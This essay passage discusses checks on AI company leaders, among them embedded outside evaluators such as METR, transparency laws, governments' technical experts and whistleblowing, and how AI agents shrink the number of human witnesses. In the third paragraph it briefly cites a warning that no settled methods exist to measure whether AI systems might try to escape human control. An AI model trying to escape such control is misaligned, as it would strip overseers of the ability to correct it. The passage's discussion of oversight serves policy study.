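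In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives.

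The complaint about authority is the most serious if the leader is the suspect. A bank can't remove its supervisor for asking awkward questions, but Anthropic could apparently end METR's access at any time. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. A law that let the government choose the evaluators and prevented the company from removing them would address much of Gyges's criticism.

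Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. Insider controls should be easier to audit, because an evaluator can count the people who can override an approval, or request access that nobody should grant and see whether anyone grants it.

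Governments have powers that evaluators lack, but most of what they learn comes from developers' own reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the framework the company wrote to comply with transparency laws has no binding provisions on internal deployments. A leader's private use of a model would be an internal deployment. Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility, but also called strong resistance to corporate power healthy in a free society.

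The danger can also come from a government. A head of state could demand exclusive access to a company's best model, and the company's leaders might be the ones who object. Forethought therefore wants technical experts in both the executive and the legislature, so that one branch can check what the other does with AI.

Whistleblowing is the only one of these checks that begins with someone who has seen the problem directly. Anthropic has proposed making it illegal for developers to lie about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, which would give employees a clear violation to report under existing whistleblower law. But employees can only report a violation they know about. As agents take over more of the work, each remaining employee sees a smaller share of it, and a leader can assign the most sensitive projects to agents alone.

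Embedded evaluators could serve as replacement witnesses. Two or three of them are easily overlooked among 5,000 employees, but in a company of 20 they would be about a tenth of the people and could follow many of the decisions that humans still make. Like anyone else, they couldn't read everything the AI agents do without AI systems of their own, running on computers that the company's leader can't access.
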